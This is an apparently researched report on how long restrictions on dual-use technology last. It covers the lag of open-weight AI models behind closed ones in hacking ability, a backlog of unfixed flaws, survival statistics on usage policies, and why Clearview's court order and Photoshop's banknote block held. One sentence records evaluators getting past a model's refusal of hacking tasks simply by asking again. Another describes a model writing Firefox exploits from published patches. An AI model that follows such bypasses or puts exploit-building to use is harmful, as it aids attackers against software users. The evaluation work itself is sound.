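For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51 on an index of general ability. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so that was the lag. But Fable 5 had just scored 60. The lag measures how long ago closed models were where open-weight models are now, not how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. That could take longer if closed models have just made a large jump.

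AISI tested models' hacking ability in two ways. It gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also had them carry out whole attacks unaided on simulated company networks. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's equivalent of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has run its own tests. So has Epoch AI, the research organisation that published *Open-weight models*.

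| Tester | Open-weight model | What the test measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
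| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions, possibly because developers can train a model on material resembling a public test. The longer lag AISI found on whole attacks suggests that open-weight models also have more trouble with long tasks, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks.

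It is also unclear whether the lag in hacking is shrinking. AISI put it at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025 and four to seven months for 2026 models. Epoch AI's later figure for GLM-5.3 is at the top of the 2026 range. If Epoch AI counted from the model's release in August, GLM-5.3 was roughly as good as the best closed models of January or February. CAISI and AISI's short tasks had already placed GLM-5.2 at about that level in June.

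None of these estimates puts an open-weight model level with Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release in July, was well below the newest closed models. If a lag of six to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have been due between early October and early November. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. AISI warned that past lags don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that closed models made in April.

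A developer may not need a new base model to close the gap. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that all of the improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training on the same base. The model's scores for exploiting flaws still more than doubled, and its hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai had expected.

Attackers may also accept a weaker model if it is cheap. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again.

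### What defenders did with the delay

The main argument for a short delay is that defenders who get the best model first can fix the flaws it finds before attackers get an equivalent. AISI calls this head start "preparation time". For the delay to work, defenders only need to fix enough of the important flaws before the restriction ends.

Anthropic publishes a count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which companies and governments use widely and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for 22 May, about six weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

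| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws fixed doubled between the two dates, but the number still open tripled because Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. Most of what the models found had not reached a maintainer. By November, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them.

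These figures probably make the repair work look somewhat worse than it is. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may not know about some fixes. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, often because maintainers had asked for them. Some of those reports will be false alarms that need no fix.

Other evidence points the other way. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck checked Anthropic's detailed records and found only 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's headline count was 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The flaws also seem to be less serious than Anthropic first suggested. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

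The shortage is mainly of people to confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. But maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 it had reported by then, and an average over the fixed flaws leaves out those still waiting.

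Organisations with paid staff did much better at fixing flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Business customers used Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these companies could change their code directly, whereas open-source fixes usually go through volunteers. Early access was therefore most useful to organisations that could already fix their own code, and some of the fastest repairs didn't depend on it.

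A security fix protects people only after they install it, and with open-source software, the fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users get the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack flaws in Firefox by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who starts from a published fix doesn't need a model as good as Mythos, because the fix shows where to look.

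The delay may have been useful even though repairs were slow. If Anthropic had sold an unfiltered Mythos Preview to everyone in April, volunteers would still have had too little time to fix the flaws, and attackers would have had the model as well. The backlog is arguably a reason to keep the restriction for longer, but that would also keep out defenders. Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the best tools, far more than it had approved by June.

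The vendor can't prolong the delay once someone publishes an equivalent model, so the defenders' best chance is to fix flaws faster. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in Claude credits for groups that secure open-source software. Claude can write fixes as well as find flaws, but maintainers still need time to check the results.

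## How often do restrictions end, and how fast?

Nine of the written restrictions described so far have a usable start date, and vendors have ended five of them. The best estimate is that half of such restrictions end within about six and a half years. This estimate is weak, because reading Amazon's case differently is enough to cut it to 16 months. Among restricted tools, the median time to a leak is 21 months, but nobody knows how many similar tools have never leaked.

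### The dated cases

| Restriction | Instrument | Start | First known breach | Relaxation or leak | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons | Pledge | June 2018 | None known | February 2025 | Ended |
| GEDmatch: police search only users who opt in | Terms of service | May 2019 | None known, but a warrant overrode it in 2019 | None known | Last confirmed in December 2019 |
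| Axon: no face matching on body cameras | Pledge | June 2019 | None known | December 2025 | Ended, on the broad reading |
| Amazon: no police face recognition | Pledge, then contract | June 2020 | Alleged only | Narrowed within 16 days | Standing in narrow form |
| OpenAI: no military use | Acceptable use policy | February 2023 or earlier | Probable, date unknown | January 2024 | Ended |
| Meta: no training of rival models | Licence | July 2023 | None known | July 2024 | Ended |
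| Meta: no military use of Llama | Use-based licence | July 2023 | None known | November 2024 | Ended for some military users |
| Anthropic: limits on weapons and surveillance | Acceptable use policy | June 2024 or earlier | None known | Looser for the Pentagon's partners by January 2026 | Standing |
| OpenAI: limits in its Pentagon contract | Contract and hosted access | February 2026 | None known | None | Standing |
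| Cellebrite in Serbia | Vetted sale | June 2019 | February 2024, perhaps December 2023 | None known | Unclear |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Hosted access | 2022 or earlier | 2022 | None | Standing; some services cut off |
| Cobalt Strike | Vetted sale | 2012 | Mid-2010s | Mid-2010s | Leaked |
| Brute Ratel | Vetted sale | December 2020 | July 2022 | September 2022 | Leaked |
| Shellter | Vetted sale | February 2023 | April 2025 | April 2025 | Leaked |
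| LLaMA | Approved researchers | February 2023 | March 2023 | March 2023 | Leaked |
| Mistral's early model | Approved customers | September 2023 at the earliest | January 2024 | January 2024 | Leaked |
| Anthropic's Mythos-class models | Vetted hosted access | April 2026 | Reported on the first day | Opened with a filter in June 2026 | Standing for hacking |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Selected partners | August 2026 | None known | Opened after two weeks | Ended |

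Some cases have too few dates to include. For example, nobody outside Google knows whether the DeepMind condition of 2014 still applies. The orders against NSO and Rite Aid are excluded because the companies cannot lift them.

Two of the start dates may be too late. A copy of OpenAI's changelog on ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, shows that OpenAI merged two older sets of rules into a single usage policy on 15 February 2023. It lists no other change until 10 January 2024. The military ban was therefore probably in force for about 11 months or longer, and OpenAI may have carried it over from one of the older documents. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect on 6 June 2024 but replaced an earlier version, which may have contained the same restrictions.

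### Counting restrictions that still stand

Averaging only the restrictions that have ended would leave out the censored cases, which were still in force when last observed. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they usually handle it with the Kaplan-Meier estimate.

The estimate follows the cases by age, starting with a surviving share of 1. Each time a restriction ends, the share falls:

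new share = old share × (1 − endings ÷ cases still at risk)

A case is at risk at a given age if it lasted at least that long and was still under observation. A censored case is at risk up to the age at which it was last known to stand. It then drops out without lowering the share, but it still affects the result because later endings are divided by fewer cases.

Five of the restrictions are enough to show how this works.

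| Age in months | Case | At risk | Calculation | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Meta's military ban ends | 5 | 1 × (1 − 1/5) | 0.80 |
| 30 | Anthropic's limits still stand | 4 | No change | 0.80 |
| 77 | Axon's ban ends | 3 | 0.80 × (1 − 1/3) | 0.53 |
| 78 | Amazon's ban still stands | 2 | No change | 0.53 |
| 80 | Google's pledge ends | 1 | 0.53 × (1 − 1/1) | 0 |

The median is the age at which the share first falls to half or less, which here is 80 months. The share then drops to zero because the oldest case in the example, Google's pledge, ended at that age, so the zero doesn't mean that no restriction can last longer. If Google had kept its pledge, the share would have stayed at 0.53 and there would be no median.

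The estimate also depends on when Amazon's ban was last observed. The 78 months run to early December 2026, but the latest AWS terms known to contain the ban are from May, when the ban was 71 months old. If Amazon's case is followed only to 71 months, just two cases are still under observation when Axon's ban ends. The share of restrictions still in force then falls to 0.40, and the median is 77 months.

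### How long written restrictions last

For the nine written restrictions, an ending means that the vendor allowed a central use it had ruled out.

| Age in months | Case | At risk | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | GEDmatch's opt-in rule, last confirmed | 9 | 1.00 |
| 9 | OpenAI's limits for the Pentagon, standing | 8 | 1.00 |
| 11 | OpenAI's military ban ends | 7 | 0.86 |
| 12 | Meta's ban on training rival models ends | 6 | 0.71 |
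| 16 | Meta's military ban ends for some users | 5 | 0.57 |
| 30 | Anthropic's limits, standing | 4 | 0.57 |
| 77 | Axon's ban ends | 3 | 0.38 |
| 78 | Amazon's ban, standing | 2 | 0.38 |
| 80 | Google's pledge ends | 1 | 0 |

The median restriction lasts 77 months. An estimated 57 per cent of restrictions last at least five years, but with so few cases the usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 20 to 94 per cent.

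The result depends even more on what counts as an ending. Amazon narrowed its ban after 16 days, and the table counts the narrower rule as the same restriction. If the narrowing counts as an ending and the other eight cases are unchanged, the surviving share falls to 0.44 at 16 months, so the median drops from 77 months to 16.

Anthropic's case is also open to dispute. The company loosened its rules for the Pentagon's partners but kept two central limits. Meta, by contrast, counts as having ended its military ban because it exempted some military users. A critic could fairly object that both companies made exceptions for the military and that the table treats them differently. Two stricter definitions avoid such judgements:

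- If any narrowing or exception counts as an ending, seven of the nine restrictions have ended and the median is 16 months.
- If only outright deletion counts, three have ended and the median is 80 months. Axon's ban then still stands as a promise not to sell the cameras.

Uncertain start dates matter less. If OpenAI's military ban was two years older than the changelog suggests, the median is still 77 months.

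### How long before a restricted tool leaks

Leaks need a separate estimate because they end a restriction without any decision by the vendor. Of the seven products with usable dates, five leaked. The fastest was LLaMA, after about a week, and the slowest was Cobalt Strike, after roughly 36 months, which is the middle of its likely range. The other two are censored, meaning that they had not leaked by the time observation ended. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 itself after two weeks, so it could no longer leak. The weights of Anthropic's Mythos-class models have not leaked in eight months, as far as anyone knows.

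The share of restrictions still in force falls to 0.86 when LLaMA's ends, 0.69 when Mistral's ends and 0.46 when Brute Ratel's ends, so the median duration is 21 months. That median describes neither AI models nor security tools well, because both leaked AI models got out within 4 months, while the restrictions on all three security tools lasted at least 21 months.

The bigger problem is that five of the seven products are in the table because they leaked. If we added five similar tools that vendors had sold under restrictions for five years without a leak, the surviving share after 36 months would rise from zero to 0.52, so the estimate would no longer have a median. Five is an arbitrary number, but probably many more than five restricted security tools have never made the news.

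### Endings that came together

The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that each restriction ends independently of the others and that its chance of ending depends on its age. The military bans don't fit this well. OpenAI, Meta and Google ended theirs between January 2024 and February 2025, when the bans were about 11, 16 and 80 months old, respectively. The date seems to have mattered more than the age of the ban, which suggests a common cause, such as growing government demand for military AI. If that demand had come three years later, Google's ban might have lasted almost ten years.

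The same pattern appears across all nine written restrictions. Adding up the time that each one was in force and under observation gives almost 27 years, with about one ending for every five years. But the endings are unevenly spread:

| Period | Combined time in force | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 to December 2023 | 16 years | 0 |
| January 2024 to December 2026 | Just under 11 years | 5 |

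If restrictions ended independently and at a steady rate, there would be about a 1 per cent chance of all five endings falling in the later period, so at least one of those assumptions is probably wrong. The contrast between the periods is somewhat exaggerated, because the dividing line was drawn with the dates already known, and counting Amazon's narrowing in 2020 would add an ending to the first period. Still, the median of 77 months may be a poor guide to how long a restriction announced today will last. If the pace since 2024 continued, a new restriction would have a little under a 40 per cent chance of ending within a year.

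Two of the nine cases come from the same Meta licence and two from OpenAI, so together they provide less information than nine independent cases would. The true range of uncertainty is probably wider than the already very wide range above.

### What the news misses

Most of these cases became known because a journalist, researcher or campaigner wrote about them. They are more likely to write about a broken promise than a kept one, so the table probably has too few restrictions that have lasted, which makes restrictions look shorter-lived than they are. It probably also has too few that vendors quietly dropped, since nobody may have compared the old text with the new. That omission makes restrictions look more durable than they are. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

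There seems to be no systematic count of how often AI companies loosen their usage policies. The closest study covers safety frameworks, in which AI developers promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and to act on the results. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions. Of the changes to the substance of an existing commitment, 75 per cent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent document.

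By Zhu's count, the revisions weakened, removed or moved 230 of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions, or 43 per cent. The rate varied a lot. Anthropic's revision of its framework from version 2.2 to 3.0 affected 56 of 69 commitments, while one of xAI's revisions affected 1 of 42. The average is probably too high for a typical revision, because Zhu left out five Anthropic revisions for which the company had published a marked-up text. Zhu traced one of these separately and found only five substantive changes among 61 commitments.

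The study is also relevant to how many relaxations the news misses. When a developer published some account of its revision, a reader could not fully identify 64 per cent of the substantive changes from that account. The figure fell to 30 per cent under a looser standard that required only a mention of the general type of commitment. On the stricter standard, developers left out 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, while its announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

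Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help classify the changes, and no other person classified them independently. When other Claude models repeated part of the work, they often disagreed about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, but the main findings held. A larger problem is that safety frameworks bind the developer, while usage policies mainly bind customers. A company may loosen the two for different reasons, so the 43 per cent can't simply be applied to military bans. The findings are still good evidence that AI companies' written commitments often weaken between versions, and that outsiders who rely on announcements would miss many of the changes.

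A separate review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), found the same kind of weakening at xAI. In February 2025 the company committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers access to fuller versions of its publications.

Pledges also fail when a company keeps the text but doesn't carry it out. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53 per cent. On the promise to secure model weights, the one most relevant to leaks, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights without publishing anything about it.

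Open Terms Archive is collecting better data on usage policies. It has tracked 56 sets of terms from 12 generative AI services since 11 November 2025 and checks them twice a day, so it can date a change closely even if the company doesn't announce it. It also records the policies that stay the same. If each service had one central restriction and these ended at the average rate in the table above, about two would end each year, so researchers would need several years of data for a useful estimate.

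### What inspectors find

Customers' breaches are harder to count than changes to a restriction's text, but the US government inspects some of the goods that American companies export. The results give a rough outside estimate of how often approved buyers turn out to be a problem.

| Type of check | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arms, fiscal year 2021 | 256 | 30% unfavourable |
| Arms, fiscal year 2024 | 341 | 36% unfavourable |
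| Arms, fiscal year 2025 | More than 350 | 27% unfavourable |
| Dual-use goods, checks related to Russia and Belarus, fiscal years 2022 and 2023 | 676 | 6% unfavourable, 14% unverified |

The arms figures come from the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, and they don't measure the rate of misuse. According to *Export Controls*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, officials check only about 1 per cent of authorisations and choose them partly by looking for warning signs. They make some checks before the government has approved a sale, when the buyer does not yet have the arms and so cannot have misused them.

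An unfavourable result can also mean many things. In 2024 the most common reason was that the buyer refused to cooperate, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Only four cases, about 1 per cent of all those closed that year, involved passing the goods on without permission. Refusal to cooperate was again the most common reason in 2025, with 55 cases, according to the same firm.

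Dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, are a closer match for face recognition or an AI model. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) reports that inspectors found signs of non-compliance in 38 of 676 checks on high-risk buyers. In another 94, they could not reach a verdict, for example because they could not find the buyer or get into the building. The rate of non-compliance was therefore at least about 6 per cent, and could have been about 20 per cent if every unverified case hid a breach.

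These inspections are rare. From fiscal year 2020 to 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security selected 642 exports to China and Hong Kong for checks after delivery, or about one in 14,600. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that inspectors never carried out 23 of these checks. Staff left another 76 open past the deadline, half of them for more than a year. Even a government with inspectors abroad can evidently lose track of its checks, and most technology vendors have no inspectors.

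Inspections find problems that the news doesn't report. The US Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations by foreign governments that had received American arms, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). Officials had learned of only 12 from the news or social media, and the foreign governments had reported 15 themselves. By contrast, journalists, researchers or the people affected revealed almost every known breach by customers of Cellebrite, NSO and Microsoft. If vendors inspected their customers, they would probably find many more breaches.

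Inspectors are much better at finding missing weapons than at detecting forbidden uses. GAO pointed out that the Defense Department did not design its monitoring to detect whether governments use arms for unauthorised purposes. Officials count the items, check the locks and look for signs of tampering. A phone-unlocking device in Belgrade could pass the same checks even though an officer had used it on a journalist's phone.

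## Which restrictions have held, and why?

Two restrictions have held unusually well. Since May 2022 a court order has barred Clearview AI from selling its face database to most private buyers in the United States, and the organisations that can enforce it have apparently never gone back to court. Photoshop has refused to open detailed images of banknotes since October 2003. In both cases, people outside the company wanted the restriction and had some way to press for it.

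Comparing pairs of cases that differ mainly in one respect can help explain why some restrictions survived, which looking only at the survivors can't do. These pairs support some explanations much better than others, and no single condition keeps a rule's text unchanged, customers compliant and other vendors from supplying the restricted use.

### Clearview AI's court order

Clearview collects photos of people from the internet, computes a "faceprint" from each face and lets customers search with a photo of someone they want to identify. It offered this to companies and wealthy individuals as well as police forces. NCJA's *Clearview Agrees to Restrict Access to Its Facial Image Database* reports that a lawsuit named the Chicago Cubs baseball team and the actor and investor Ashton Kutcher as customers.

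The ACLU and five other organisations brought that suit in May 2020 under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). This 2008 law requires a company to notify people and get their written consent before it collects their faceprints. It also lets private parties sue (EPIC, *Clearview AI Banned From Selling Facial Recognition Database Access to Companies*, 2022), so the ACLU did not have to wait for a prosecutor or regulator. Clearview argued that BIPA did not cover conduct outside Illinois and that the First Amendment protected its business (DAIL, *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*). The judge let the case proceed in August 2021. Clearview admitted nothing, and the parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether it had broken the law.

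The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) took effect on 11 May 2022.

| Who may not have access | Until | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States | No end date | Access that fits BIPA's exemptions or its rules on notice and consent |
| Government employees acting outside their official duties | No end date | None |
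| State and local agencies in Illinois, including the police | 11 May 2027 | None, but federal agencies in Illinois may have access |
| Private companies in Illinois | 11 May 2027 | None, even where BIPA would allow access |

BIPA exempts financial institutions, according to ASIS International's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI’s Overall Business*, so Clearview could probably still sell to a bank outside Illinois. The ACLU won the ban covering Illinois police by suing Clearview, their supplier. Don Zoufal, a legal adviser to the Illinois police chiefs' association, noted that the ACLU could not have won it by suing the state, because BIPA also exempts state and local government.

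Clearview can't lift the order on its own. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* binds any successor to the company, and each of the six plaintiffs can enforce it alone. The plaintiffs promised not to sue over the same practices again, but only as long as Clearview complies. A breach could therefore expose the company to new lawsuits as well as penalties for disobeying the court.

The agreement also has weak points. Only the parties can enforce it, so a person whom a private customer identified illegally would have to persuade one of the six plaintiffs to act. The plaintiffs can take Clearview to court over a forbidden customer, but the agreement has no audit clause and gives them no right to see the customer list. The nationwide ban lapses if a legislature changes the law to allow such sales, which gives Clearview a reason to lobby. The order also limits the database itself much less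 than it limits who can search it, since Clearview had to delete its old faceprints but could create them again under an exemption in BIPA.

As of early December 2026, the ACLU's page on the case listed no filing after the order. That is weak evidence of compliance, because the plaintiffs might not know about a secret customer. (In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a Clearview settlement, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, but that was a separate deal with people whose photos the company had used.)

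### Banknote detection

In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, authorised work on a system to stop people from counterfeiting money with home computers. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which now has 36 members, developed it. Colour copiers already checked for a pattern of small circles that many countries print on their notes. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) describes how a newer system, whose workings were not public, then spread to image editors, scanners and home printers. It relies mainly on a digital watermark hidden in the note's artwork (Mitchell, *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*). When the software detects a protected note, it stops, shows a message and directs the user to a website about the rules for reproducing money.

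The central banks approached manufacturers and gave them the code for free, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). The US Federal Reserve would not say how many had adopted it. Adobe added the block to Photoshop in October 2003 and said other software companies had adopted it earlier.

Customers noticed the block within months. On 7 January 2004 Kevin Connor of Adobe wrote to the Bank of Canada that "the online outcry" had "finally begun", and asked it to approve his draft reply. In the draft, he conceded that the block stopped people from scanning their own banknotes even for a legal purpose, and suggested that they ask the authorities for approved images. Foster (2004) told other American officials in an email, *Cat's out of the bag*, that the draft was fine with a few small edits.

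The block has changed little since. In December 2025, Ripps complained in *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it* that the latest version of Photoshop would not open his photo of a receipt with some cash. An Adobe employee replied that the central banks had requested the feature, and Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* gives the same explanation. By then the restriction had lasted more than 22 years, longer than any of the pledges, policies and licences in the survival estimates. The central banks' contract for the watermark technology runs to the end of 2029.

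Counterfeiters still use home equipment. Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) describes a woman who scrubbed the ink off $5 notes with a toothbrush and reprinted them as $50 and $100 notes on an ordinary printer. Digital methods accounted for less than 1 per cent of the counterfeits detected in the United States in 1995 and 54 per cent in 2005, according to the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006). Nextgov reported a share of nearly 60 per cent about eight years later.

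These figures don't prove that the block failed. Much of the shift to digital methods came before Photoshop had the block. In 2001, 93 per cent of the counterfeiting operations that US authorities shut down were using digital methods. Counterfeits are also rare. Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, puts them at about one in 80,000 notes, compared with an estimate of one in 10,000 from 2005 data. She attributes the fall at least partly to more secure notes and better public education. The block may have helped, but nobody knows how many more people would have tried counterfeiting without it. It probably deters curious people more than determined criminals, since Murdoch found that some minor changes to an image prevented detection.

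### What protects the text

A restriction is harder to drop if an outsider can enforce it. Clearview and Amazon both barred a class of American customers from using their face recognition. Amazon narrowed its ban within sixteen days by writing its own contract terms. Clearview would need a judge's approval or a change in the law to narrow its ban, and the plaintiffs could oppose the move in court.

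Clearview had voluntarily stopped selling to private customers before the settlement, which left it free to start again. Some months before it settled, it told investors that it was considering more private sales, in sectors such as financial services and property, according to Today's General Counsel's *What Can You Do With A Few Billion Faceprints?*. Under the order, Clearview would need to fit each sale into one of the exceptions, which looks feasible for a bank but much harder for an estate agent.

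An outsider's right to enforce a rule is much weaker if the vendor can dispute the court's authority over it, as Clearview's dispute with the UK's data protection regulator shows. The regulator fined the company £7.5 million and ordered it to delete data. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the two sides were still arguing in October over how far British law reaches foreign firms.

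The Clearview order is less than five years old. Google's pledge on weapons lasted longer, although Google could have dropped it at any time. So the evidence shows that an order is harder to end than a pledge, but it doesn't yet show that orders last longer.

Narrow rules may survive better than broad ones, but not all of them last. OpenAI deleted its broad ban on military use but kept a narrower one on weapons in the same policy. Meta's ban on using Llama to train rival models was also narrow, but it lasted only a year.

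Narrow rules may also look more durable than they are, because when a vendor cuts back a broad rule, the narrow one that remains seems to have lasted. Amazon's ban on police use of face recognition is an example.

The banknote block is narrow in a more useful way, because the software needs to recognise only the note and not the user's purpose. Few other forbidden uses have a feature that software can recognise so easily. Because the software ignores purpose, it treats Ripps's receipt and a counterfeiter's scan alike. Adobe can accept that because very few photos contain banknotes, but a face recognition company could not sell a product that blocked every face.

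### What protects practice

Hosting helps a vendor most after it learns of a breach. Microsoft ran the data centres that Unit 8200 was using, so it could cut the unit off. Cellebrite also wanted to stop a government customer, but it no longer controlled what it had sold, and Russian officials kept using a Cellebrite device after the company ended sales to Russia.

The banknote block still works after two decades, even though it runs on the customer's own computer. The check is built into the product, and most users have no reason to remove it. Anyone who wants to get around it can try altering the image or using other software. Hosting also doesn't stop a vendor from changing its own rules. OpenAI ran its models on hosted services when it deleted its ban on military use.

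Vendors also act sooner when a breach becomes public. Unit 8200 had used Microsoft's cloud for years, but Microsoft acted within two months of the press reports. Since the customer, contract and technology had not changed, publicity most likely prompted the response. But publicity does not always lead vendors to act. Cellebrite apparently kept Kenya and Jordan as customers after Citizen Lab published forensic evidence from both countries. These cases show how vendors have behaved, but they leave out any breaches that vendors stopped quietly.

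The buyer's power also matters. Most police officers had to accept the opt-in rule at GEDmatch, the DNA website, but one did not because a court had issued a warrant ordering the company to cooperate.

The Pentagon was a far more powerful customer than a single police officer, but it failed to change the text of Anthropic's two remaining limits, and Anthropic chose to lose the business. A strong buyer therefore threatens a restriction mainly when the vendor can't refuse, as with a warrant, or isn't willing to lose the business. OpenAI and Google accepted "any lawful use" terms without such a dispute.

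### What affects availability elsewhere

A restriction is more effective at keeping a capability from buyers when they have few substitutes. Amazon and Axon both ruled out a form of police face recognition. Police could immediately get an equivalent of Amazon's product elsewhere, but apparently no force had face recognition on body cameras until Axon's own trial years later. That delay may be partly due to how badly the technology worked on a moving camera.

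A vendor's limit does not necessarily hold for long just because its product has few substitutes. The Pentagon expected Claude to be hard to replace on its classified networks, but moved most of the work to other models within months. A rich customer can pay rivals to build what it needs, so substitutes may appear once such a customer starts looking for them.

Substitutes may help a restriction stay in the contract while making the restricted use easier to obtain elsewhere. Police who can buy face recognition from Clearview have little reason to press Amazon to lift its ban, so the ban can remain indefinitely while stopping almost nobody. By contrast, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic hard over its restrictions partly because it depended on Claude.

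If every vendor adopted the same restriction, users would have no unrestricted substitute. The banknote block comes closest, since it covers image editors, scanners and printers from several manufacturers, but it still has gaps. Declan (2004), writing on the Politech mailing list, doubted that the volunteers who developed GIMP, a free image editor, would care what a government asked of them.

OpenAI, Google and Meta had similar limits on military uses of their AI, but all three deleted or loosened them. No outside body had asked for these limits or kept them consistent with each other. When one company dropped its ban, the others had less to gain from keeping theirs, because the military could buy from a rival anyway.

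The central banks, by contrast, asked for a common system, paid for its development and kept maintaining it. They could also threaten regulation. In 2004 the European Central Bank wanted EU rules requiring manufacturers and importers to build the system in, according to The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*. The CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls adoption voluntary but adds that a number of countries are considering legislation, purchasing preferences and import restrictions. A manufacturer that dropped the system would save little and might provoke a law. The AI companies faced pressure from a government that wanted fewer limits.

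### Did anyone want the forbidden use?

Perhaps none of these conditions matters much, and restrictions last when few buyers want what they forbid. A vendor whose rule turns away no paying customers has no reason to change it. This would explain why the AI companies' military bans ended so close together.

It also fits much of the Clearview case. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said of the settlement that the company's position on private sales "remains unchanged". Clearview kept its government market, and US immigration authorities were still paying for its product in July 2026, according to Cushing and Masnick in *Clearview stories*. Clearview may have agreed to the order because the order cost it little. In Britain, where the company has kept fighting, Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argues deleting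 the data could end its business.

But low demand can't fully explain why these restrictions have held. Clearview had private users before the lawsuit and told investors it might seek more. Photoshop users have objected to the banknote block since 2004, and counterfeiters presumably want to edit banknotes too. Axon's chief executive said its police customers wanted face matching, yet the company kept it off their cameras for years.

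A better version of the argument is that a restriction lasts when the vendor would make little money by dropping it. Adobe would gain almost nothing, because hardly anyone chooses an image editor for its ability to open pictures of cash. Axon would have gained little while the technology was too poor to sell. This version fits nearly every case, which is partly a weakness. Outsiders rarely see the sales a vendor turned down, so they tend to infer low demand from the fact that the restriction lasted, which makes the argument circular.

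Clearview may soon provide a better test. The ban on its sales to Illinois police expires on 11 May 2027, while the nationwide ban on most private sales continues. The ACLU's lawsuit alleged that Clearview had worked extensively with Illinois police since 2019, so there was demand before the order. If those departments sign up again within a few months, the order probably kept them away. If they don't, the result will be harder to interpret, because they may have found another supplier.

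### Ranking the conditions

The ranking below reflects how well the cases support each condition, not how much good the condition would do. It omits low demand because nobody has measured demand separately from how long the restrictions lasted, but low demand could still explain any result about text.

| Rank | Condition | What the evidence is mainly about | Reason for the rank |
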